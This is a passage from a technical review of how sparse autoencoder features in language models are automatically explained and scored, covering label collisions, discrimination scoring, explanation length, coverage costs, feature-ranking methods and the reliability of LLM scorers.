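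With only 235 labels, more than half of that loss is unavoidable. Even if each label covered the same number of features, the labels could provide at most log₂ 235 = 7.88 bits, 1.62 bits too few. The other 1.23 bits are lost because a few labels cover so many features. The ten most common labels cover 39 percent of the collection.

Labels often leave out details that their writers knew. Seventy features have an additional note, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Several features are labelled "plural nouns", but according to their notes, some are active in algebra, some in scientific text and code, and some in multiple languages. A catalogue that keeps only the labels loses these distinctions.

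McCann's figures are weak evidence about dictionaries in general, because the paper is a single-author preprint and its feature counts do not add up. It describes 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not the stated 722. The label counts are consistent with one another, however.

The choice of features is a bigger problem than the missing 24. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels concern singular or plural forms, and the other two are "he" and "she". This suggests the features came from work on grammar tasks, where similar labels are expected. A random sample of the same size would probably cover more varied subjects and have fewer shared labels. But a full dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so it is much harder to give each one a distinct three-word label.

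McCann also pools features from both models and from many layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 combinations of layer and component, so someone who already knows a feature's layer and component would have to choose among five or six on average. The labels provide 62 percent of the information needed to identify a Gemma feature, compared with 81 percent for a Pythia feature.

Pooling explains only part of the overlap, since ten features at a single location share the label "she" and nine at a single location share "he". The method also misses some overlap because it counts only identical labels. It treats "plural nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural subjects" as three different explanations, although a reader would struggle to tell the features apart.

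McCann expects the problem to be at least as severe in machine-written explanations but did not test this. Its severity probably depends on how long the explanations are. Neuronpedia's list of 20 recent short explanations, some only one word long, contains "cute" three times, for features in layers 19, 23 and 27 of Llama 3.1 8B. Full sentences like those in Zhang and Wang's study will rarely be identical, but they can still have nearly the same meaning. Across the 95,206 pairs of features Zhang and Wang compared, explanations tended to be more similar when the features' decoder directions were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

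Giving two features the same explanation is sometimes correct. Zhang and Wang examined pairs of features from the same dictionary whose decoder directions nearly coincide. In about 30 percent of these pairs, the two features were active on almost the same tokens, so one explanation would be right for both. In about 22 percent, they were active in largely different places. In one such pair, from a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one feature is active on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". "Third-person pronouns" would fairly describe either feature but hide the difference.

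For another pair of features, the risk of collision depends on what the explanation describes. One feature is active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the test texts, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, with only seven tokens in common. Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts, such as "His ultimate". Both directions usually made "aim" more likely as the next word. An explanation could therefore distinguish these features by where they are active, but not by their effect on this word.

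### Testing whether an explanation identifies its feature

McCann argues that detection scores cannot reveal collisions, and proves that two features with the same explanation must receive the same score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. The result is true almost by definition, and it covers only the case in which no description of those texts could tell the features apart.

A detection test can show that two different features share too broad a label, but only if it includes texts on which the features differ. Suppose a feature that is active on plural nouns in algebra is labelled "plural nouns". Random excerpts are full of plural nouns, so the scorer would make many false predictions and the label would score badly. The test would miss a label that is too broad within a rare subject, such as "heart failure", because few random excerpts mention that subject. Ordinary detection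 is therefore least informative about specialised features that share a label.

McCann proposes a test called discrimination scoring, which compares a feature *f* with the *k* features most similar to it. The similarity of two features is the number of texts on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. For each similar feature *g*, the test uses pairs of texts. One text, *t*⁺, activates *f* but not *g*, and the other, *t*⁻, activates *g* but not *f*. The scorer reads the explanation *E(f)* and estimates the probability *J* that each text activates the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which *t*⁺ receives the higher probability, averaged over the similar features:

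$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\right]$$

For example, *f* might be active on plural nouns in algebra and *g* on plural nouns in biology. The two texts could be "The coefficients are real" and "The enzymes are active". The explanation "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so the score should be about 0.5. If the explanation is "plural nouns in algebra", the scorer should favour the first text nearly every time.

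With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the scorer has to judge 32 pairs, or 64 texts. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score, but he seems to count a detection score as a single judgement. Paulo and colleagues used 200 excerpts per feature when they ran a detection test on their sampling methods, so discrimination scoring need not take more computation. It does require a record of which features are active on the same texts, which a pipeline can compute from the activations it has already collected.

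McCann describes the procedure but reports no scores from it. *Massive Activations* includes a related test, in which some of the inactive excerpts activate another feature with a similar decoder direction. Qwen2.5 32B wrote explanations for random samples of 100 features from each of eight models. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.72 and 0.83 with random inactive excerpts, and between 0.64 and 0.71 in the harder test. Depending on the model, the explanations lost 30 to 47 percent of their advantage over chance.

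The explainer in that study could write a full sentence, so the difficulty extends beyond labels of two or three words. Some of the decline may come from the scorer, which has to make finer distinctions from short excerpts.

McCann also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation, which needs no further calls to a language model. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", a label shared by 101 features, would become about 0.009. This correction is easy to defeat, because adding a different meaningless word to each copy of the label would restore the original scores. It also penalises an accurate label when the network represents the same concept in several layers. It is more useful for finding explanations to recheck than for ranking them by quality.

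### Whether longer explanations are better

Zhang and Wang tested the effect of length by writing explanations for the same 2,240 features under three length limits. To measure how well each explanation predicted the strength of a feature's activation, they had a scorer rank three texts, one with high activation, one with medium and one with low. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six, or about 17 percent.

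| Maximum length in the prompt | Token cap | Average length | Exact order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 40 | 23.0 words | 57.3% |
| 30 words | 80 | 29.3 words | 58.9% |
| 60 words | 160 | 35.5 words | 60.2% |

The longest explanations had 54 percent more words than the shortest but were right only 2.9 percentage points more often. Zhang and Wang raised the cap along with the requested length, so some of this gain may come from sentences no longer being cut off at 40 tokens rather than from added detail. A run with the 15-word instruction and a high cap would separate the two effects. A more capable explainer might also use the extra length better than Mistral 7B, which on average wrote little more than half of the 60 words it was allowed.

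When different features are compared, shorter explanations seem to score higher. Zhang and Wang rank features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation on a token. Among the most dominant quarter of features, high-scoring explanations averaged 22.3 words and low-scoring ones 23.9. Among the least dominant quarter, the averages were 22.1 and 23.3.

These differences are small, and they do not show that extra words make explanations worse, since a feature without a simple pattern probably takes more words to describe and is also harder to predict. The experiment is better evidence for choosing a length limit because it compares explanations of the same features.

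An explanation's content seems to matter more than its length. For dominant features, the high-scoring explanations tended to describe general patterns of language, such as conjunctions or commas in a list. The low-scoring ones often listed details of XML, a markup format for data. One explanation that named several XML tags and attributes led to no correct orderings.

Longer explanations also did not close the gap between the most dominant quarter of features and the rest. The dominant features scored 4.5 percentage points lower with the 15-word instruction, 4.1 points lower with 30 words and 4.8 points lower with 60. These features contribute most to the SAE's total activation, so poor explanations of them affect a large part of any analysis that uses the SAE.

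### Features with several meanings

One possible reason for the gap is that dominant features respond to more than one thing. Zhang and Wang tested this on artificial activations generated from 128 known concepts. They trained 105 SAEs on these activations and looked for the concept, or pair of concepts, that best matched each feature. For the most dominant quarter of features, the average correlation was 0.62 with the best pair of the form "A or B", 0.45 with the best single concept and 0.14 with the best pair of the form "A and B".

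Pairs have some advantage in this comparison because there are 8,128 of them and only 128 single concepts. To limit the effect of lucky matches, Zhang and Wang chose the best match on one half of the data and measured its correlation on the other. The number of candidates cannot be the whole explanation, because the "A and B" pairs were just as numerous and still matched poorly. The result may not fully carry over to language models, because the artificial concepts are much simpler than those in a language model.

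A single short phrase is a poor fit for an "A or B" feature. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. A brief explanation might name only one of the two, which would miss many activations, or give something they share, such as "proper names", which would cover far too much. A higher length limit would leave room for both subjects, but the explainer could still use the extra words to elaborate on one.

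Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that existing explanations tend to be too broad and ignore the possibility that a feature has several meanings. They instead divide each explanation into separate components and use a tree-based method to refine it over several rounds. They report that both this format and the method improve explanation quality. McCann mentions a related 2025 system, SAGE, which keeps several parallel explanations for one feature.

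In this format, the explanation of the Socrates feature could have one entry for the philosopher and another for the city. A pipeline could test the entries separately, remove any that match no activating text, and prompt the model for a new one when some activating texts match no entry. If the format also required a closing mark, a missing mark would show that the output had reached its length limit. The extra entries would need more words. Zhang and Wang found a small gain from longer explanations, but their experiment changed the length and not the format, so that gain is not a reliable estimate of what the extra entries would add.

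## Which features are explained and what full coverage costs

A study that explains the top ten features in each layer, using a dictionary of 16,384 features per layer, covers 0.061 percent of the features. This share is the same for any number of layers. In a model with 26 layers, the study would explain 260 of 425,984 features.

Coverage in published work ranges from less than this to almost complete. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, explained 540 of about 2.1 million features in Llama 3.2 1B, or 0.026 percent. Bouzid and colleagues explained 16,299 of the 16,384 features in their radiology dictionary, or 99.5 percent. The difference is partly due to cost and partly due to purpose, since some studies need only features of a particular kind.

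### What explaining and scoring cost

Andrylie and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the 40 strongest examples of each feature and tested the explanations with detection and fuzzing, using 100 excerpts for each test. The explanations cost about $5, or 0.9 cents per feature, and the scoring cost about $45, or 8.3 cents per feature. At the same rate, explaining and scoring every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would cost about $1,500, and doing so for 26 such dictionaries would cost about $39,000. Their own 16 dictionaries, with 131,072 features each, would cost about $194,000.

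Scoring an explanation costs more than generating it because the scorer processes far more text. The explainer reads 40 short excerpts once, while the scorer reads 200 excerpts in small batches, each of which repeats the instructions and the explanation. For 100 excerpts, Paulo and colleagues counted 17,000 input tokens per feature for detection and 19,600 for fuzzing. About 71 percent of those tokens are repeated text that a provider can cache, which may lower the bill.

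The table below scales published prices to dictionaries of 16,384 features. All the tests in it use 100 excerpts per feature.

| Work | Model | Per feature | One dictionary | 26 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, detection and fuzzing (Andrylie and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 9.3 cents | $1,520 | $39,400 |
| Detection and fuzzing (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 70B | 1.3 cents | $207 | $5,400 |
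| Detection and fuzzing (same source) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.7 cents | $1,920 | $49,800 |
| Embedding score (same source) | Small embedding model | 0.05 cents | $8 | $213 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once (same source) | Llama 70B | 3.6 cents | $590 | $15,300 |
| Simulation, one token at a time (same source) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.19 | $35,900 | $933,000 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt. Providers of the leading closed models do not offer these, so researchers who use one of those models as the scorer have to pay for the more expensive form.

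Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations at $200 per million features, which looks low. Their scoring figures imply a price of about 35 cents per million tokens for Llama 70B. At that price, the 1,280 tokens of excerpts per feature would alone cost about $440 per million features. Even so, writing explanations would account for only a few percent of the total cost.

Testing explanations on 100 excerpts per feature costs far more than generating them. In July 2024, EleutherAI published GPT-4o mini prices of $160 per million features for generating explanations and $125 for testing them with detection or fuzzing. The $125 covers a single prompt with five excerpts per feature. A test with 100 excerpts takes 20 such prompts, or about $2,500 per million features.

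Model prices change quickly, so token counts are a better basis for a budget than old dollar amounts. The cost of scoring *N* features is

$$C = \frac{N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})}{10^6}$$

where *t* is the number of input or output tokens per feature and *p* is the price in dollars per million tokens. With the token counts from Paulo and colleagues, detection and fuzzing for 16,384 features take 600 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens. Every dollar in the price of a million input tokens therefore adds $600 to the cost of one dictionary.

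If the prompts in the language study were as long as those in the other study, the formula puts its $45 scoring bill at about $2.30 per million input tokens. That rate is between those for Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of model could explain most of the difference in price between the two studies.

A researcher with little money could explain every feature and score only a random sample. At the GPT-4.1 rate, 16,384 explanations would cost about $152 and scores for 1,000 of them about $83, for a total of $235 instead of $1,500. The sample would show how good the explanations are on average but not which of the other 15,384 are wrong, so anyone relying on one of those would have to score it first.

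### Explainers that start from the feature's direction

Other researchers have tried to produce explanations with fewer resources or to improve their quality. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain a feature from its decoder direction alone. They added the direction to the model's internal activations while it read a fixed prompt, and trained the later layers to write the explanation. The training data were features and their explanations from Neuronpedia, with the weak explanations filtered out by a language model. Once trained, the model can explain a new feature without activating examples.

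Meng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each new explanation agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. Explanations from their best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed for 52 percent of 1,000 features that met the ordinary quality standard and 56 percent of 1,000 that met a stricter one. Versions built on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did much worse, with agreement of 4 to 11 percent in the latest layer tested.

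The large model needed little training data. It reached 41 percent on the stricter set with 1,500 training features, compared with 56 percent with 48,000. Researchers could therefore write conventional explanations for less than 1 percent of a 262,000-feature dictionary and generate the rest. They would also have to pay for the explanations that the filter rejects. The trained model also worked on a different dictionary for the same layer without further training.

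Measuring agreement with Neuronpedia can understate how accurate the trained model's descriptions are. For example, one feature's strongest token is always "forever". Neuronpedia describes the feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", which fits the evidence better. However, the quality filter removes features without a clear pattern, so agreement would probably be lower across a whole dictionary.

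*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the feature's direction, but uses the network's response to improve the explanations. The explainer, a language model, writes several explanations for a feature, and another language model writes texts that fit each one. The researchers measure how strongly these texts activate the feature, then train the explainer to prefer the explanations that led to the strongest activations. They repeat this once with the improved explainer.

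SAEExplainer's reported generative accuracy for one layer of Gemma 2 9B was 46 percent. Generative accuracy measures how reliably texts written from an explanation activate the feature. Neuronpedia's default explanations, written by GPT-4o mini, scored 21 percent, and explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 40 and 39 percent. The test features were new to SAEExplainer, but it had an advantage because it was trained using a similar measure. On a separate measure of how well the explanations describe activating text, SAEExplainer was slightly ahead in this layer and slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in the other layer tested.

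He and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation than writing each explanation once, and Meng and colleagues note that good training explanations are expensive to produce. Transluce, an AI research organisation, still uses the usual activating examples but has trained an open eight-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions, so this step no longer needs a large commercial model.

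Cheaper explanations save little if researchers still score every feature. In the language study, a free explainer would have cut the bill from $50 to $45. Cheaper explanations would save a larger share for someone who explains a whole dictionary but scores only a sample of its features.

### How researchers choose the top features

Researchers who explain only part of a dictionary usually rank its features and explain the highest-ranked ones. The easiest ranking is by activation strength, which the pipeline has already recorded. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this ranking on a network that identifies aircraft in photographs. The dictionary has 8,192 features, and each image provides a grid of 49 patches. Sharma ranked the features by their average activation over their 50 strongest patches and looked through the images for the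 top 100. Sharma then tested eight of these features by measuring how suppressing a feature or blurring its image region changed the network's predictions.

The study therefore inspected 1.2 percent of the dictionary and tested 0.1 percent. Sharma chose the eight features because they were visually interpretable and covered different parts of an aircraft, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. They are good evidence that the dictionary has some features for recognisable parts, but they don't show how many, because Sharma would not have chosen features that looked meaningless. Even some of the eight were mixed. One responds mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and the image patches that activate it most strongly all come from Boeing 737s.

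A ranking by the strongest activations also tends to select features with a few high peaks. The ranking uses 50 of the roughly 49,000 patches in the test images, or about 0.1 percent, so a feature with moderate activations on thousands of patches could rank low. Activation strengths are also comparable across features only if all decoder directions have the same length. Doubling a feature's activations and halving the length of its direction would leave the reconstruction unchanged but move the feature up the list.

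For each feature, Andrylie and colleagues measured the share of tokens that activated it in each of 15 languages. They kept features that were active on more than 10 percent of tokens and at least 98 percent of examples in some language. A feature counted as specific to that language if its share in every other language was less than half as high. For example, a feature active on 30 percent of Thai tokens and 12 percent of Hindi tokens could count as Thai, but if it were active on 16 percent of Hindi tokens, it would be shared.

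This rule finds broad features, so it leaves out a feature for a rare Thai word even if that feature is specific to Thai. It may also miss many English features. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that the dictionary splits English into narrower features because English dominates the training data, and that these features are not active often enough to qualify.

Frequent features account for more of a dictionary's activity than their number suggests. In these dictionaries, exactly 32 features are active on each token, so a feature active on 10 percent of tokens accounts for about 0.3 percent of all activations in its layer, although it is only one of 131,072 features. Reporting the share of activations explained, as well as the share of features, would give readers a fairer idea of what a study covers.

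#### Ranking by the damage from removal

Some researchers instead rank features by importance. They remove one feature at a time from the SAE's reconstruction (called ablation) and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This seems a better guide to what the model relies on than activation strength. But the top-ranked features may depend on the random starting point of the SAE's training.

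*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether features recur when several SAEs are trained on the same model and text with different random seeds. A feature counts as recurring if another run has a feature with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur. In the five most affected models, including GPT-2, the averages ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 features chosen at random.

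This happens because a few extremely large activations make most of the variation in a layer fall along a single direction, which an SAE can rebuild in many ways. Suppose the activations are (10, 0), where the first number lies along the dominant direction. Features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both with an activation of 6.25, rebuild it exactly because their second components cancel out. Another training run might instead find (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which work equally well with activations of about 8.33.

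Removing one of the first pair leaves (5, 3.75). The model loses half of the dominant component and gains a second component that should not be there. In the four models tested in *Massive Activations*, removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction reproduces 88 to 100 percent of the damage. Much of a top feature's apparent importance therefore comes from the imbalance between features that its removal creates, and an explanation of the feature may describe one SAE's solution more than anything in the model.

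The problem is worst among the top-ranked features, which are the ones that studies with little coverage choose. In the five most affected models, the top features recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole, for any list length from 10 to about 150. Gemma 2 2B and 9B were exceptions: 87 and 92 percent of their top 50 features recurred, respectively.

One remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, which raised the share of recurring top features to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Another is to keep the existing SAE and exclude features aligned with that direction from the ranking.

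#### Ranking by association or by effect

Researchers who study a behaviour often choose features whose activations are associated with it, for example by correlation. They may then amplify or suppress those features to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the association does not in general determine what amplifying or suppressing a feature will do.

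In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Suppressing the feature ranked first by association barely changed this probability, while suppressing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. This example was chosen after the overall results were known, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

Their alternative, called attribution, estimates the effect of the intervention directly:

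$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

*H* is the model's activations on a prompt, Δ(*H*) is the change the intervention makes to them, and *F* is an output, such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradient ∇*F* measures how fast the output changes with each activation. If an intervention changes two activations by −1 and 0.4, and their gradients are 0.2 and −0.5, the predicted change in *F* is (−1 × 0.2) + (0.4 × −0.5) = −0.4. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt, which is much less computation than testing every feature separately.

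Correlations across natural prompts can fail to show what an intervention would do, because an intervention can change activations in ways that the prompts do not. If an activation has the same value on every prompt, for example, correlations cannot show what would happen if it changed. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activations can differ along at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside those directions.

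The gradient correctly predicted whether suppressing a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of cases where suppression had any effect. A linear fit to the observed activations was right in only 17 to 35 percent of those cases, which is worse than random guessing. This is probably because the linear fit uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier ones.

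Attribution is therefore a better basis for choosing features to intervene on. It is less useful for choosing features to monitor, because monitoring depends on whether a feature is active when the behaviour occurs. It also approximates small changes to one chosen output, so a list of features that matter for naming languages would be a poor guide to those that matter for medical text.

When researchers use any ranking to select features, it is sensible to explain a random sample as well, which would show how much the selected features differ from the rest. Researchers who rank features by explanation score have an extra reason to do this, because scoring the features again can change their order.

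### Features that drop out of the count

A study that reports explanations for every eligible feature may leave out a large part of the dictionary. A pipeline that uses 40 activating examples to write an explanation and 100 more to test it needs 140, and many features have fewer. In the 131,000-feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 30 percent of the features in each layer were active no more than 200 times in ten million tokens, including the 15 percent of features that were never active. If researchers excluded that 30 percent and explained 98 percent of the rest, they would cover 69 percent of the dictionary.

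The share of rare features depends on the dictionary and the text. In the smaller 16,000-feature dictionary for the same model, only about 10 percent of features were active fewer than 200 times. With text from the Pile, the share in the larger dictionaries fell from 30 to 15 percent. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data. A general sample may contain hardly any text that activates them.

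These exclusions matter most to people with specialised interests, because a feature for a rare disease or an unusual programming library is more likely to fall below the threshold than one for commas. Running the subject model over more text would find enough examples to include some of these features, and would require extra explainer calls only for those that reached the threshold.

Leaving out dead features is easier to justify, since a feature that is never active has nothing to explain. But a feature is called dead because it was never active in a particular sample, and it may be active in other text. Someone who plans to use a catalogue on medical records should therefore check for dead features on medical records.

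Bouzid and colleagues left out only 85 features for lack of examples. They took their examples from the SAE's own training data, which matched the dictionary closely, and the dictionary was small. On average, 256 features were active on each token, so a typical feature could have had thousands of activating tokens in their sample of 500,000.

Almost every feature had an explanation, but many of the explanations were not useful. Only 288, or 1.8 percent, had a detection F1 score above 0.75, and about 7,500, or 46 percent, scored below 0.5. The explanation "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings" was attached to 17 features with a score of 0.50, and it could describe much of any follow-up X-ray report.

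A catalogue would be easier to judge if it reported how many features the dictionary contained and how many of them were dead, were too rare, had an explanation, and had an explanation that passed a stated threshold. For the radiology study, readers need both "99.5 percent explained" and "1.8 percent explained well", since both descriptions are accurate.

### Concepts that have no feature

Even a perfect explanation of every feature would leave out any concepts that the model uses but the SAE has no feature for. Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet by checking lists of known concepts. Concepts that were rare in the training data were less likely to have a feature, and larger SAEs had features for more of these rare concepts. Their largest SAE still had no feature for some of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

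The usual measure of reconstruction quality can hide how much is missing. If a share *w* of the variation in a layer lies along one dominant direction, an SAE can score well by rebuilding that direction and little else. *Massive Activations* gives an approximate correction for an SAE that rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly:

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

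In GPT-2, *w* is 0.97, so the unexplained share of the variation outside the dominant direction is about 33 times the reported share. A dictionary that leaves 0.4 percent of the total variation unexplained leaves about 13 percent unexplained outside that direction. The most extreme case is Qwen 2.5 7B, where dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the total variation but left 33 percent of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. These percentages can't be converted into a number of missing concepts, because part of the error could come from slightly wrong values for concepts that do have a feature.

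In the five models most affected by the dominant direction, only 47 to 63 percent of all features recurred in a second SAE trained on the same activations. If one SAE can miss so many of the features in another, neither is likely to capture everything the model represents.

The work of explaining features can lead researchers to choose a less complete dictionary. Bouzid and colleagues tried dictionaries with up to 16 times as many features as the layer has activations, and the largest gave the best reconstruction. They chose one with four times as many, partly because the larger ones would have needed more calls to a language model. A smaller dictionary is easier to explain in full, but it may not separate some concepts that a larger one would.

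### Which claims need full coverage

Partial coverage does not weaken a claim about a single feature. Andrylie and colleagues describe a feature in layer 5 of Llama 3.2 1B as active on the word "Thailand". Anyone can check this against the feature's activations, even though two million other features have no explanation. Partial coverage also doesn't prevent testing of the language classifier they built by counting which language-specific features are active in a text. Using labelled texts, they found that it performed slightly worse than fastText, a standard tool for the task, and they could measure this without knowing what the other features mean.

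A claim about what share of features have good explanations needs either full coverage or a random sample. In the radiology study, 61 of the 16,384 features, or 0.4 percent, had an F1 score above 0.85. A paper that presented only those would make the dictionary look highly interpretable. A random sample of a few hundred features would have shown that good explanations were rare, at a small fraction of the cost of explaining every feature.

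Claims that something is absent are much harder to support. Suppose that ten of a dictionary's 16,384 features respond to a patient's age. A random sample of ten features would include any of them only 0.6 percent of the time. Even a sample of 1,000, which is large enough to estimate most rates well, would miss all ten more often than not. Ranking the features before sampling would help only if the ranking happened to favour features that respond to age.

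Even with an explanation for every feature, a researcher who searched the catalogue for "age" would miss any feature whose explanation was too vague to mention it. It is more reliable, and usually cheaper, to collect texts that state a patient's age and similar texts that do not, run the model on both, and look for features that are active on only one set. This checks the whole dictionary and requires no explanations. If no feature separates the two sets, the dictionary probably has no single feature for age, but the model may still represent age in a way that the SAE did not capture.

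## What automatic scores can and cannot confirm

Researchers usually use a language model to score how good explanations are. How far these scores can replace human judgement depends on the scorer, the excerpts in the test, and how much the scores vary when the test is repeated.

### How closely scorers agree with people

On everyday text, a good scorer agrees closely with ordinary readers. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train SAEs that discourages them from spreading one concept over several features. To check their automatic score, the researchers asked three people with high-school-level English to do the same task as the language models on 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the annotators read activating examples with the active words highlighted, wrote an explanation of at most 30 words, and predicted which of 15 new excerpts would activate the feature.

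The three annotators' predictions matched GPT-5 mini's 97.3 percent of the time, so only about 12 of each annotator's 450 predictions differed from the model's. The scores for individual features agreed less well, with correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three annotators. Average scores in this study were around 0.9, so most features' scores were only one or two predictions out of 15 apart, and a single disagreement could move a feature far up or down a ranking.

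Jin and colleagues compared two strong scorers and found that replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 changed the average scores of five SAE designs by less than 0.01.

The human study was small and covered features that any English reader can judge, such as one for words describing round shapes. It did not include text that takes training to understand, such as clinical notes. The annotators and the model also started from the same activating examples, so an unrepresentative set could have misled both in the same way without lowering their agreement.

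Weaker models are less dependable scorers. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked several models to rate whether a text expressed a concept clearly, partly or not at all, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79 percent of those it rated as clear, but only 45 percent of those it rated as partial. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, agreed on 21 percent of the clear cases. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which can also be wrong.

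The strongest argument for automatic scores is that they are cheap enough to test a whole dictionary of features. Human checking isn't feasible at that scale, even when a person would do it slightly better.

### Why easy negatives favour broad explanations

Researchers call the inactive excerpts in a test "negatives." Most pipelines choose them at random, which makes them easy to reject. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't." An explanation that mentions only "stop" can still score well, because few random excerpts contain the word.

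Suppose a test has 100 excerpts that activate a feature, half containing "don't stop" and half containing "won't stop", and 100 that don't. One explainer writes "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and another writes "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow.

| Explanation | Random negatives, none with "stop" | Negatives that all contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 100% correct | 50% correct |
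| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 75% correct | 75% correct |

The broad explanation scores higher with random negatives, because it covers every activating excerpt and those negatives never include the cases it gets wrong, but it scores lower with harder negatives. A pipeline that keeps the higher-scoring explanation would therefore tend to collect overly general descriptions if it used random negatives. The missing exception in the heart failure example also went undetected because the negatives didn't test for it.

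Ma and colleagues look for inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, because these are more likely to disprove a wrong explanation. The harder test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* showed that using more similar inactive sentences can lower scores considerably.

Scores from a test with hard negatives are not comparable with scores from an ordinary test, and they depend on how the researchers define similarity. If the negatives are so close to the activating texts that even a correct short description cannot separate them, a low score may reflect the length limit. Reporting both kinds of test would show how well an explanation identifies the general subject and how well it distinguishes activating texts from similar ones.

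### Separate measures for separate faults

A single score also cannot tell a researcher what is wrong with an explanation. Puri and colleagues measure four properties separately.

Clarity tests whether someone could use the explanation to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the researchers compare the resulting activations with those on random natural text:

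$$G = \left|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

Here *a*_c is the activation on a text with the concept and *a*_n is the activation on a text without it. Clarity is 0.8 if the concept text has the higher activation in 90 percent of pairs, and zero if it does in half of them.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts that a language model has rated for whether they express the concept. Purity uses those ratings to measure whether the strongest activations all come from texts that express the concept, so it falls when the feature also responds strongly to something else.

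Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers amplify the feature by different amounts and record the share of continuations that express the concept. If *R*₀ is the share with the feature switched off and *R*_max the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

A feature that raises the share from 10 to 55 percent has a faithfulness of 0.5.

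The pattern of scores can indicate what is wrong. One feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts in the test contain few other mentions of belts, but clarity is low because a model that writes new sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing. This explanation needs to be more precise. For another feature, the explanation covers the main concept but purity is low, which suggests that the feature has further meanings that the explanation omits. That feature needs a longer explanation or a better dictionary.

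Puri and colleagues also examined explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from an earlier project, which had written them with a model trained to achieve high simulation scores. The top 10% by simulation score were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Choosing explanations by simulation score therefore did not favour those that covered everything the neuron responded to. This fits Puri and colleagues' view that simulation tends to favour broad explanations.

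The four measures need more computation than a single measure, and they rest on simplifying assumptions, for example that a text either expresses a concept or does not. A language model still makes all the judgements. The measures are best suited to finding out why a particular explanation fails, after a score that needs less computation has picked it out.

### Whether a repeated test gives the same score

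A score is hard to use if it changes when someone repeats the test with different excerpts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how often this happens. They studied Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and computed four scores for each feature: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They then varied four choices in the pipeline, one at a time:

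- the source of the text, which was the Pile, another web collection called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code
- the random draw, with five different samples of ten excerpts from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, using each original explanation and three paraphrases of it

For comparison, they also varied the design of the SAE, using three types of dictionary for each model. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

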